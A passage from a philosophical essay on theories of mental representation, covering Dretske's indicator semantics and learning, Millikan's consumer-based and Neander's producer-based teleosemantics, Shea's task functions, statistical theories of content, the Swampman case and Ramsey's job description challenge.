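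Alternatively, the magnetosomes may have the function of indicating the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly near the bar magnet and the bacterium was unlucky. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, calls this the distality problem, since it concerns how far out into the world the content lies. Evolutionary history doesn't settle the question, because magnetosomes helped the bacteria's ancestors both by tracking the field and by leading them away from oxygen.

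Dretske conceded that a creature this simple gives no reason to prefer one description, and he asked what one would have to add. Suppose the bacterium also had a light sensor, which could trigger the same avoidance because the surface is brighter. Neither the field nor the light would then be necessary for the internal state, so the state wouldn't have the function of indicating either one. They share a connection with oxygen. A critic can answer that the state indicates "field or light", which brings back the disjunction problem. Dretske responded by adding learning. If the creature can associate new stimuli with the danger, the list of stimuli that trigger the state keeps growing. He assumed that the content stays the same, so no list of stimuli can be the content.

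The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Someone who thinks a creature's representations change a little each time it learns a new cue has no reason to accept it. The argument does explain why Dretske, who had treated learning as one source of functions among others, came to treat it as essential.

### The rat and the light

In *Explaining Behavior* Dretske combined functions with learning. He used "indication" for roughly what he had earlier called carrying information. An internal state C indicates a condition F if C wouldn't occur unless F did. C *represents* F if it also has the function of indicating F. The new part was his explanation of how a state gets such a function without a designer.

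*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates Dretske's account with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that delivers food, in this case only while a light is on. At the start of training, the light produces some state C in the rat. C indicates the light but has no effect on what the rat does with the bar. Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. As this is repeated, C gradually comes to cause pressing. It wouldn't have done so if C had not indicated the light, because C would not then have marked the occasions when pressing brought food. So the fact that C indicates the light helps explain why C now causes the rat to press. In Dretske's view, C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a simple sort of belief. If something else later triggers C in the dark, the rat presses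 the bar in error.

Training gives C control over a movement, and C has this control because of what it indicates. C need not carry more information about the light than it did before training, so the mutual information between the light and C could be the same in the trained rat and the untrained one.

Asking why the rat pressed the bar can mean asking what set off the movement. The light came on, C occurred, certain motor neurons fired and the paw went down. Dretske called the event that starts such a process its triggering cause. The question can also mean why C leads to pressing rather than to scratching or nothing. Whatever made the system that way is the structuring cause. Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens whenever the day grows warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This doesn't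 explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door. Maybe it lets the dog out in hot weather, or maybe somebody did it as a joke.

Dretske wanted beliefs to be structuring causes because he worried that the brain might work by electricity and chemistry alone, with the information in it making no difference. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his comparison with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had been nonsense. If the contents of our beliefs were as irrelevant to our movements as her words are to the glass, nobody would do anything because of what they believed. Dretske replied that the electrical properties of C do cause the paw to move, and that what C indicates explains why they have that effect. To allow for this, he counted behaviour as the whole process of C causing the movement.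 On this account, if somebody else pushes the rat's paw onto the bar, the paw moves but the rat hasn't pressed the bar.

Lockery and Stich checked whether learning in real nervous systems has the form that Dretske needed. Biologists knew little about how a rat learns to press a bar, so Lockery and Stich looked instead at *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons for different regions of the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew stronger, while its response to an unpaired sensory neuron did not. This is classical conditioning, which differs from the learning Dretske described because the shock comes whatever the animal does. It also strengthens a connection that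 was already there. Lockery and Stich argue that neither difference matters, because what the neuron indicated still explains why its connection grew stronger and the neighbouring one did not. The slug is good evidence that nervous systems select connections in roughly the way Dretske described, but it doesn't settle whether the result is a belief.

### Which feature the state indicates

Stephen Stich, who co-wrote that comparison, did not think that functions had solved the disjunction problem. In his version of the rat's box, in *Building Belief* (Stich 1990), the experimenter closes a switch that both turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. C then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich accepts that C doesn't have the function of indicating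 the experimenter. But he sees no way to decide whether its function is to indicate the light or the availability of food, and he complains that Dretske gives no analysis of functions that would help. His other example is a dog that has learned to hide when it hears its drunken master fumbling with the lock. The dog's internal state could be about the noise, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

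Dretske's answer was that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C came to cause the movement. Lockery and Stich apply this to one of his own examples. Most monarch butterflies taste foul, and viceroys, which look like them, are harmless. A bird that has eaten a few monarchs avoids both. The bird learned this only from foul-tasting monarchs, so Dretske's answer seems to imply that its state represents those and not the occasional monarch that tastes fine. By the same reasoning, if food follows only some of the rat's presses in the light, its state represents only the flashes that led to food, though no rat could tell those flashes from the rest. The alternative is that the state represents everything that sets it off, but then neither the bird that avoids a viceroy nor any other animal ever makes a mistake.

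Lockery and Stich conclude that the account is too coarse for human beliefs, since a person can believe that an insect is a monarch, not merely that it is a monarch or a viceroy. They still think it is useful in studying animals, where it explains, for example, why one rat presses the bar when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. Richardson is more optimistic and argues that a detailed analysis of functions can settle Stich's cases. Even without such an analysis, Dretske's account gives a reason to say that the rat uses C as a sign of something, though it is much less successful at determining what C is a sign of.

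### Whether past indication explains present behaviour

The structuring cause of the rat's behaviour lies in its training, which may have ended months ago. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, finds it implausible that we are asking about this kind of cause when we ask for someone's reasons. If a man opens a window, we want to know what he wanted and what he thought opening it would do, not how he learned about windows. Ludwig imagines becoming convinced that someone has existed for only five minutes. We would still explain that person's behaviour by his beliefs, but on Dretske's account he has no beliefs, because he has no history of learning.

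Past events can explain present ones. In an example of Dretske's that Richardson describes, a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car. The general later turns the key and triggers the explosion, but the terrorist's earlier work explains why turning the key caused an explosion and didn't start the engine. Learning leaves wiring behind in much the same way. The man who came into existence five minutes ago is a harder case, because Dretske has to deny that the man believes anything, however sensibly he behaves. I don't think many people would accept that about a human being because of a theory about rats, although our intuitions about such a case may not be very reliable.

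Ludwig also objects that beliefs aren't tied to particular movements. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may insult you back, hit you, plan your public embarrassment or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Reward tied the rat's C to one movement, so what C indicated explains only that movement. A defender can reply that learning recruits a state for a role in combination with other states, rather than for a single movement. Ludwig considers this reply but doubts that reward could do this, because rewards act on whatever stimuli reach the animal, while a belief's role depends on its content and that of the beliefs around it. This seems to be a real gap, but it matters more for a theory of human belief than for the question of whether the rat uses its information about the light.

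### The charge of circularity

Dretske said that C gets its meaning when learning gives it control over behaviour. He also said that meaning explains behaviour, which on his account requires that learning gave C control because of what C meant. Lynne Rudder Baker first objected that these claims are circular, in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief* (1991). Ludwig makes a similar point about timing. By the time C has the function of indicating the light, it already causes the rat to press, so having that function can't be why it came to do so. Dretske sometimes said that C acquires the function and the control at the same moment, but learning still can't select a state for a property that the state acquires only by being selected.

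His defenders reply that learning selected C because it *indicated* the light, which it did before training began. This removes the circularity, but Richardson points out that indication then explains the wiring, while meaning, which can be true or false, arises afterwards and explains nothing. Ludwig discusses a further reply, that mentioning a belief's content is a way of pointing to the earlier indication that explains the wiring. He finds this mysterious, because one could mention the earlier indication directly.

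Richardson proposes a different way to avoid the circularity. He supposes that a mechanism in the brain keeps any internal state that carries information about the world, because information tends to be useful. Such a state would have what he calls a standby function. It would have the job of indicating something, and therefore a meaning, before it was connected to any movement. Learning could later connect it to a movement because of that meaning. This removes the circularity, but as Richardson recognises, it makes it hard to say what distinguishes a state on standby from one that merely happens to carry information. The proposal also allows a state to represent something that no behaviour yet depends on, which is close to the position that Dretske's account of learning was meant to improve on.

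The defenders' reply seems the best of these, provided one isn't trying to show that reasons are causes. The loss is serious for Dretske, who had that aim, but it matters little to someone who wants to know how a system comes to use the information it carries.

### Whether information does the structuring

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that even this smaller claim is too strong. In their view, Dretske can treat facts about meaning as structuring causes only if he divides meanings so finely that nobody would recognise them. They consider facts about information better candidates, but conclude that the structuring causes of behaviour are instead facts about certain things having occurred together.

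The rat example shows why one might think so. During training, C occurred while the light was on, and pressing the bar at those times brought food. These events changed the rat's brain. The change could not have depended on whether C would have occurred without the light, on occasions that never came about. If C had coincided with the light on every trial by luck, it would have carried no information about the light, by Dretske's definition, but the rat would still have learned to press. Likewise, if an experimenter used an electrode to set off one of the slug's sensory neurons just before each shock, that neuron's connection would presumably grow stronger even though nothing had touched the siphon.

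A defender of Dretske could answer that luck of this sort doesn't last for a hundred trials. C and the light kept occurring together because C depended on the light, so the dependence indirectly explains the wiring. I find this convincing as far as it goes, and we would explain why people keep a reliable thermometer in roughly the same way. The gap also narrows if one gives up Dretske's strict definition. Mann, for instance, works out what information a bell carries for a rat from the bells the rat heard while learning, and those encounters are the same events that Hofmann and Schulte say do the structuring.

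### Behaviour that nobody learned

Many animals respond correctly to signals the first time they meet them. In 1981 Dretske allowed that a creature could have some concepts from birth, but by 1988 he had become stricter. He argued that natural selection explains why a population now consists of moths that dive when they hear a bat, since bats ate the others, but not why any particular moth dives. That moth dives because its genes made it develop that way, and they would have done so whatever had happened to other moths. A state in the moth may indicate bats, and may even have the function of doing so, but what it indicates isn't the moth's reason for diving, and the same is true of the bacteria.

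This position leaves out too much as an account of use, though it is consistent and not unreasonable as an account of reasons. A newborn animal that withdraws from heat is using information about heat in a legitimate sense, since it responds to the signal through the properties that carry the information. Dretske's 1981 condition, the one about the knocks, covers this case without mentioning history. His later condition adds that the connection must exist because of what the signal indicated. William Ramsey has objected that even a state that meets this condition may work only as a switch.

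## Theories that start from the consumer or the task

Dretske tied use to learning, but philosophers usually treat a frog's snapping at flies as a product of natural selection. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's view, a state R occurs in its visual system and its tongue shoots out. Philosophers who agree about this still disagree about what R represents, and about whether R has to carry information about the thing it represents.

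### Millikan and the consumer

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, and requires that selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. In the frog, the visual system produces a representation, R, and the motor system that controls the tongue consumes it. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that R's content is whatever R had to correspond to for such consumers to help frogs survive and reproduce in the past. The consumer's function is to get food, and it succeeded when there was food where the tongue went, so R represents that there is frog food at a certain place and time.

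On this theory R need not be a reliable sign of food. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. If nine splashes in ten are false alarms, the probability of danger given a splash is only 0.1, so no splash carries the information, in Dretske's sense, that there is danger. The splash still represents danger on this theory, even though it is usually wrong, because the dives that saved beavers' lives were the ones they made when there was danger, and a needless dive wastes only a little energy.

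Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, points out that many biological functions usually go unperformed. Human babies are rumoured to hibernate instantly when they fall into very cold water. If so, the response can have saved very few babies, but a few would be enough to give it a function. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the way something worked when it helped its bearers survive, which may differ greatly from how it works on average.

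Looking at the consumer also helps with the problem that Dretske's bacteria raised, which is how far out in the world a representation's content lies. A frog's tongue strike feeds the frog only if it catches food, so the signal that triggers the strike represents food rather than the light from a fly or the image on the retina. By the same reasoning, the bacteria's magnets represent oxygen-free water, not the magnetic field.

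The consumer is less helpful in choosing between properties of the fly. Artiga makes this point in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* about dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a small target moves across their view in a particular direction. He supposes, for simplicity, that dragonflies ate only mosquitoes. We could then explain their success by saying that they caught mosquitoes, nutritious things, or things small enough to catch. All of these properties mattered, and Millikan's theory doesn't clearly favour one.

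The content could also turn out to be absurdly specific. An infected fly might have made the frog ill, and a nearby crow might have eaten the frog, so perhaps R represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system can't have the job of producing a signal that corresponds to anything so specific, because nothing that reaches the frog's senses carries that information. This may be a good answer, but it makes content depend on what information the producer receives, which Millikan's theory had seemed able to leave out.

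### Neander and the producer

Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is wrong with determining a state's content by what makes its consumer succeed. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

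Millikan accepts the result. She replies that we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise, she says, no animal could represent food as nutritious, because animals can't see that food is nutritious.

Karen Neander's theory gives the answer that Pietroski wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system was naturally selected to respond to by producing that state. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. The kimu's visual system responds to red, so its state represents red. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It can't respond to their nutritional value, because a speck with no nutritional value would produce R just as well if it looked and moved like a fly. Since no frog was sensitive to nutritional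 value, selection could not have favoured that sensitivity, so R represents something small, dark and moving.

This definition needs a further clause, because the visual system also responds to the light that reaches the frog's eyes. Neander points out that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the thing that reflected it, and not the reverse. R therefore represents the small dark thing and not the light.

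The two theories disagree about when a frog makes a mistake. If it snaps at a speck that isn't food, R is false on Millikan's account and true on Neander's. Frogs with damage to the thalamus will also try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and R is then false on both accounts.

Neander argues that the contents she assigns fit the science of vision, which holds that perception represents the surface features of objects before the deeper properties that matter to survival. She seems to be right about explanations of what a frog will snap at, but an explanation of why there are frogs that snap at such things has to mention food. Watching frogs more closely wouldn't decide between the two contents, because Millikan and Neander expect the same snaps. Karl Bergman argues that R's content may be indeterminate, somewhat as a vague word has no sharp boundary, and that this indeterminacy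 needn't extend to human beliefs.

Ganson objects to Neander's reliance on causes, arguing that animals can judge an object's distance from visual cues that are statistically related to that distance but not caused by it. If so, an account of perception has to allow for correlations as well as causes.

### Whether a consumer needs information

Nicholas Shea raised a different objection to Millikan in *Consumers need information* (2007). Biologists often explain an animal's success by saying that it acted on a true representation. For example, a frog got its meal because R correctly represented food. But on Millikan's theory, R is true when the condition holds under which snapping gets the frog a meal. The explanation then seems to reduce to the nearly circular claim that the snap got the frog a meal because the condition held under which snaps get frogs meals.

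Shea's remedy was to add an input condition, which requires a simple representation to also carry correlational information about what it represents. Food must be more likely to be present when R occurs than when it doesn't. This correlation helps explain how the frog manages to snap at the right times.

An invented frog shows the difference. Its R occurs at random, but it lives in a pond so full of flies that half its snaps catch one. Each success depends on food being there, as in an ordinary frog, but food is no more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't, so on Shea's condition R doesn't represent food. A follower of Millikan might reach the same conclusion by counting only conditions that are specific to R and don't Normally hold in its absence. Interpreters suggested this restriction to keep R from representing oxygen and gravity, which frogs also need.

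Millikan replied that a representation's truth explains the behaviour's success without appeal to natural information. She thinks information is needed to explain the inputs to simple representational systems, but even there she prefers her own notion of locally recurring information to Shea's correlations.

Millikan seems right about a single meal, because a fly in the right place is enough to explain it. But natural selection acts on differences in how well animals do over many occasions. To explain why frogs that snap when R occurs eat better than frogs that snap at random, we have to mention that R is correlated with food.

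### Task functions

Brains don't always divide neatly into producers and consumers, because many areas send signals back and forth. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) therefore starts from the tasks a system performs. Shea defines a task function as an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised.

An outcome is robust if the system can bring it about in response to a range of inputs and circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this standard, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. An outcome is stabilised if its past effects help explain why the system produces it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to an individual's survival can each stabilise it. Deliberate design can take the place of such a history.

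Shea also defines exploitable correlational information, the kind a system can use. One thing's being F carries this information about another thing's being G if, within some region and for a single underlying reason, the first consistently makes the second more likely or consistently makes it less likely. Because the reason is the same across cases, a system can extend what it has learned to new ones. Someone seeing a tree with exactly 42 rings for the first time can work out that it is 42 years old, because the reason that connected rings with years in other trees applies to this one too.

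Shea requires the correlation to be strong enough to explain the system's success, but sets no fixed minimum, because the strength needed depends on what is at stake. An animal may do well to act on a very weak sign of a predator, since missing a real one could be fatal.

Shea acknowledges that this definition is extremely liberal. He narrows it using the notion of unmediated explanatory (UE) information. A component of a system carries UE information about a condition if the correlation between them helps explain, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must appeal to the component's role in an algorithm that the system carries out. A component that carries UE information about a condition represents that condition.

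Shea's simplest example is a toy with four components that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. The activity of component r varies with the toy's position, and component t holds a value for the place where the toy should stop. Component δ subtracts r from t, and component a turns the difference into speed. At first t changes at random from one run to the next. When the toy happens to stop at a power source, the recharge fixes t at its current value. From then on t correlates with the location of the source.

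Suppose the source is 10 units along the line and the toy starts at 3. The difference δ is 7, so the toy moves forward. At 8 the difference is 2 and the toy slows down, and at 10 it stops. The toy could also have reached the source from other starting points, so reaching the source is a robust outcome, and the recharge stabilised that outcome.

The toy's components correlate with many other things. If a lamp shines on the bench from one side, r also correlates with the brightness of the light where the toy is, and t with the brightness at the source. These correlations can explain how the toy finds the source only if we add that brightness varies with distance along the bench. Their role in the explanation is therefore mediated, so r represents position and not brightness.

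Some correlations don't help the toy reach the source. If its wheels squeak more the faster they turn, a carries information about the squeaking. But the toy would still reach the source in the same way if somebody oiled the wheels. The squeaking doesn't explain the toy's success, so a doesn't represent the squeaking.

Shea applies the same reasoning to the frog. R's correlation with small black things explains why selection favoured snapping only if one adds that small black things tend to be nutritious. R's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition, so Shea concludes that R represents a nutritious flying object. This conclusion is close to Millikan's, but it depends on Shea's choice of what to explain. If the aim were to explain how a frog picks out its targets, the correlation with small black things would provide the direct explanation.

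The definition doesn't always yield a single content. The toy's t correlates equally well with the location of a power source and the location of a place worth reaching, and both correlations explain the toy's success equally directly. Shea accepts that t's content is indeterminate between the two. Other philosophers object that his requirements are so easy to meet that too many systems count as having representations.

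Shea notes that his account resembles model-based fMRI, a method that uses brain scans to find out which algorithm a person's brain is carrying out. In a typical experiment, people choose between pairs of images whose chances of bringing a reward keep changing. Researchers look for algorithms that would produce the choices people made, then for brain areas whose activity varies from trial to trial with the quantities each algorithm requires, such as the expected reward. They also check that the areas could plausibly compute those quantities in the right order. This is a sensible way to find candidates for UE information, but the scans alone don't show that an area helps to make the choice, because activity in an area that merely received a copy of the expected reward would vary with it too.

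### Statistical theories

Neuroscientists often say that a cell represents whatever stimulus makes it respond most strongly. Several writers have turned this practice into a theory of content that mentions neither consumers nor history. Usher's version, which dates from 2001, uses a form of mutual information that applies to one state and one feature:

MI(R; S) = log₂ [P(R and S) / (P(R) × P(S))]

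This is another way of writing the quantity that Skyrms calculated for the lamp. Usher's idea is that a state represents the feature with which it shares the most information, provided that no other state shares more information with that feature. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, show how this simplifies. When one compares different features for the same state, P(R) is the same on both sides and cancels out, and P(S) does so when one compares different states for the same feature. State Rᵢ then represents feature Sᵢ if and only if, for every j other than i,

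P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ), and

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

Wolves and fat cats may sometimes trigger a person's DOG state, but dogs trigger it more reliably. The person's MAMMAL state also occurs when dogs are present, but DOG is a better sign of a dog. So DOG represents dogs. Chris Eliasmith's theory is similar but also requires a causal link between the feature and the state. Robert Rupert compares only how reliably different things cause the state, and restricts his theory to natural kinds, such as species.

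These theories avoid Dretske's demand for certainty without setting a lower threshold. They also allow a state to be wrong, since DOG represents dogs even when a wolf triggers it. They suggest that the frog's R represents something small, dark and moving rather than food, because food that doesn't look like a fly won't reliably trigger R.

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that these theories still rule out some errors that animals plausibly make. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so a predator that avoids bees may avoid droneflies too. If bees evolved to look less typical of their kind, droneflies might come to trigger the state that makes the predator avoid bees more reliably than bees themselves did. The state could not then represent bees under Usher's conditions. But if it represented droneflies, it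 would be hard to explain why the predator avoided harmless food.

Rupert is willing to accept a similar consequence. He suggests that if the state that leads a female to choose a mate correlates best with males of another species, it may represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this would explain neither her behaviour nor why the state exists.

They also object that, on such theories, killing some bees could change what a state represents. This objection is less convincing, because the theories compare the proportion of bees that trigger the state with the proportion of droneflies that do, and killing bees at random doesn't change either proportion. Suppose that 70 per cent of bees and 60 per cent of droneflies trigger the state, and that nine in ten of these insects are droneflies. The predator will be looking at a dronefly nearly nine-tenths of the time when the state occurs,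 yet the state can still represent bees, provided that no other state is a better sign of them.

A more serious objection is that these theories imply that brain areas represent activity elsewhere in the brain instead of things in the world. The fusiform face area, a part of the visual system, responds strongly to faces. But its activity usually correlates even better with activity at earlier stages of vision, through which information about the face has to pass. Usher's conditions therefore imply that the fusiform face area represents those earlier stages instead of faces.

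Eliasmith tries to prevent this by excluding anything connected to the state by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations in terms of representations, which the theory is supposed to explain. Eliasmith's exclusion also fails to exclude the light from the face and things that merely look like faces, and it rules out brain states that do represent other brain states.

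Redundancy is another problem for Usher's conditions. A person who watches and hears a moving object may represent its path in both visual and auditory areas. But if one signal indicates the path even slightly better than the other, then under Usher's conditions the weaker signal does not represent it. Rupert has proposed treating roughly equal success rates as a tie when several kinds of thing trigger one state, and one could do the same when several states track one thing. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that a predator that confuses bees with droneflies may respond to both equally often, and that this confusion would be a mistake rather than an ambiguous representation.

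Usher's conditions also can't exclude a signal that the consumer ignores. In the earlier two-part signal, the consumer copies x₁, which equals A, and ignores x₂, which equals B. If A and B agree 90 per cent of the time, x₂ is certain to be 1 when B is 1, but has only a 0.9 probability of being 1 when A is 1. x₂ is also a better sign of B than x₁ is. So x₂ represents B by Usher's conditions, although it has no effect on the output.

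A defender could apply the conditions only to states that already count as representations. Artiga and Sebastián think such a restriction is necessary, because everything in a causal chain carries information but not everything is a representation. But then idle signals would be excluded by whatever determines which states count, such as their function, rather than by the statistics. Without such a restriction, an idle signal could even prevent a signal in use from representing something. If some unread state in the frog were a slightly better sign of small dark movement than R, then R would no longer represent that movement.

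### A frog with no past

Theories that rely on selection, unlike the statistical ones, face the same problem Dretske had with the man who had existed for only five minutes. In Donald Davidson's version, a chance collision of particles creates an exact physical replica of Davidson, now called Swampman. Davidson's friends would notice no difference, but most teleological theories imply that nothing in Swampman's brain represents anything. They imply the same about a replica of a frog, even though it would catch flies as well as any other frog.

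Neander answers that our intuitions about such a case are unreliable. Anything in nature as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we can hardly help attributing functions to the replica's eyes, and then contents to its brain states. She and Millikan also compare their theories to the discovery that water is H₂O. In 1700 people could imagine water made of something else, but it doesn't follow that such water is possible. David Papineau replies that the replica might well have thoughts, but that this doesn't matter to a theory about what thoughts are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to selection can't allow even a possible exception.

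Shea's broader idea of stabilisation gives him a milder answer. The replica frog has no task functions when it first appears. But if it goes on catching flies, and this keeps it alive, catching food can become a task function without any contribution from ancestors. R can then represent food, though it represented nothing at the first snap. Shea can defend this change, which may seem odd, by saying that the role of content is to explain how a system achieves outcomes that some process has stabilised, and that at first there are no such outcomes.

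Bence Nanay avoids the problem by making a trait's function depend on what would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of history. Critics have objected to this theory for other reasons.

Like the newborn animal that withdraws from heat, the replica uses the information in R from the start, whatever R represents. The objection weakens historical theories of what a signal represents more than it weakens the claim that a consumer is using the signal.

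### Idle signals and correlated features

Shea's theory excludes x₂ because x₂ never affects the output and so has no part in the algorithm by which the system performs its task, however well it correlates with something relevant. Neander's theory also excludes it if it never made a difference to the system's ancestors, because selection would not then have favoured a mechanism for producing it. On Millikan's theory, x₂ represents nothing if no consumer has the function of responding to it.

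For Millikan, though, a signal that is not currently used may still represent something. If an injury cut the connection between a frog's visual system and its tongue, R would still represent food, because its consumer would still have the function of getting food. A consumer may also need a signal only rarely, as with the babies in cold water. An experimenter who silences such a signal and sees no change in behaviour may not have tested the animal when the signal was needed.

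The consumer does use x₁. Suppose that copying x₁ helped the system's ancestors only when the output matched B. Then x₁ represents B on Millikan's theory. It also represents B on Shea's theory, because the correlation between x₁ and A explains the ancestors' success only in combination with the correlation between A and B. On Neander's theory x₁ represents A, provided that A causes x₁ to take its value and B does not. x₁ also represents A under Usher's conditions, because A predicts x₁ perfectly.

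Flipping x₁ can't show whether the system uses x₁ as a sign of A or of B. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, an experimenter would have to find out what copying x₁ was good for before concluding that the system uses x₁ as a sign of B.

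## Whether a state that is used is used as information

Millikan, Neander and Shea would disagree about whether the signal x₁ represents A or B, but all three would say that it represents something. William Ramsey thinks this assumes too much. A state can affect behaviour, even through the properties that carry information, and still be only a link in a causal chain. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that this is true of most states that neuroscientists and designers of neural networks call representations.

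### The job description challenge

Ramsey thinks philosophers have concentrated on what gives a representation its content and neglected what makes a state function as a representation. He calls answering the neglected question the job description challenge. His opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, explains the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and this dependence gives the needle its content. But someone could fully understand the dependence without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, and this use is what makes a compass function as a representation.

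People use their minds to read compasses, but a theory of the mind can't put another mind inside the head to read the brain's signals. It has to describe what a representation does in terms of causes or computations, and what it describes must be recognisable as the role of a representation. Ramsey imagines a theorist who calls some structure in an organism a pump and, when asked to explain, says that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move something from one place to another, so the theorist has described a sponge. Similarly, someone who calls a brain state a representation, but explains only that one event causes it and that it causes another, has described a relay rather than a representation.

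Ramsey argues that calling a state a representation may add nothing to an explanation, even if scientists can define the term as they like. Roitblat, a psychologist, defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and thought its existence hardly worth disputing. Ramsey compares this to a theory that "representations" cause most diseases, where the word turns out to refer to viruses and bacteria. The germs explain the diseases, and calling them representations adds nothing. He also notes that people who call a state a representation expect to explain some of the system's failures by saying that the state was false, and Roitblat's definition doesn't entitle them to do that.

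### Receptors and relays

A receptor, in Ramsey's sense, is a state that some condition in the world regularly and reliably causes. According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thinks this notion leads scientists to find representations in the edge-detecting cells of visual cortex, in the frog's fly detectors and even in the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey. But a gun's trigger also regularly and reliably causes changes in the firing pin. If being a receptor were enough to make something a representation, the pin would represent whether someone had pulled the trigger. By the same reasoning, smoke would represent fire, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. Ramsey finds these consequences absurd and concludes that being a receptor is not enough.

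The firing pin is the hardest of these cases for anyone who equates representation with use. Smoke and rust needn't have a consumer, but the cartridge is arguably a consumer of the pin's movement, because it responds to the same movement that carries information about the trigger. An experimenter could stop the gun from firing by locking the pin, or fire it without touching the trigger by pushing the pin forward. These are the results one would expect from a signal in use.

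Dretske required a representation to have the function of indicating something, which excludes smoke and rust. This requirement less clearly excludes the firing pin, because gunsmiths put pins in guns so that they will move when the trigger does. Dretske could answer that the gun has learned nothing. But Ramsey asks how a state works, and the pin's history makes no difference to how it works now.

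Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes Ramsey's more direct argument against Dretske. Someone plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. The planter relies on how the shadow depends on the sun's position, but wants shade, not information about the sun. Somebody else could use the same shadow as a sundial. So people can use a thing because it responds reliably to a feature without using it as a representation of that feature. Brains might use their receptors in the same way.

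A person sitting under the tree benefits from the shadow itself and would be just as cool under a cloud, whereas a person using the shadow to tell the time benefits only because it corresponds to the sun's position. In this respect the frog's R is more like the shadow used to tell the time, since snapping when R occurs feeds the frog only if there is a fly. Morgan points out that Ramsey overlooks Dretske's condition that the success of the behaviour must depend on the thing indicated. This condition weakens the analogy with the tree, but the analogy with the firing pin holds up better, because the pin's movement is useful to the shooter only if it happens when she pulls the trigger.

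The flytrap is an intermediate case between the frog and the gun. Selection presumably favoured plants whose traps closed on insects, and a trap that closes on a falling twig seems to have made a mistake. Someone who thinks R represents food because of what it did for the frog's ancestors will find it hard to deny that the plant represents prey. They could accept this, or look for something that frogs have and plants lack.

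### Maps and grooves

Ramsey rejects some kinds of internal representation but accepts structural representations, which stand in for something by sharing its structure, as a map shares the layout of a town. His example is a toy car that has to follow an S-shaped road and has a groove of the same shape inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels. A second car in Ramsey's book has rods instead of the groove, and pushing a rod inwards turns the steering wheel the opposite way. Ramsey would say that the groove stands in for the road, while the rods are only relays.

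He believes that older theories, which treated the mind as a computer manipulating symbols, relied on structural representations, while theories based on neural networks mostly rely on receptors. If the newer theories are right, he thinks, psychologists are drifting back towards behaviourism without noticing. Morgan cites several replies that neural networks contain structural representations too. In one, Shagrir describes a model of how the brain keeps track of where the eyes are pointing. The network's stable states lie along a line, and each point on the line corresponds to an eye position.

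Morgan's own objection is that the two kinds of representation were never distinct. He notes that shared structure is easy to find. A map of the New York subway has the same pattern of connections as the stations, but some group of neurons in a passenger's brain may have that pattern too, and the map surely doesn't represent those neurons. Ramsey answers that the behaviour that scientists are trying to explain determines what a structure represents. On this view, a map in a rat's head represents the rat's surroundings because scientists want to know how the rat gets home. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have represented nothing in particular until scientists studied the rats.

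He prefers an account by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, which has three conditions. A system A represents a system B if A is homomorphic with B, if causal influence from B sets up and maintains this homomorphism, and if A can guide an animal's behaviour towards B. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations, though it may map several things onto one. The shadow of Ramsey's tree provides an example. If the tree has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of the shadow on level ground is

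L = h / tan θ

A tree 10 metres high casts a shadow of 5.8 metres when the sun is at 60 degrees, 10 metres when it is at 45, and 17.3 metres when it is at 30. A higher sun always means a shorter shadow, so ordering the shadows by length also orders the sun's positions by height.

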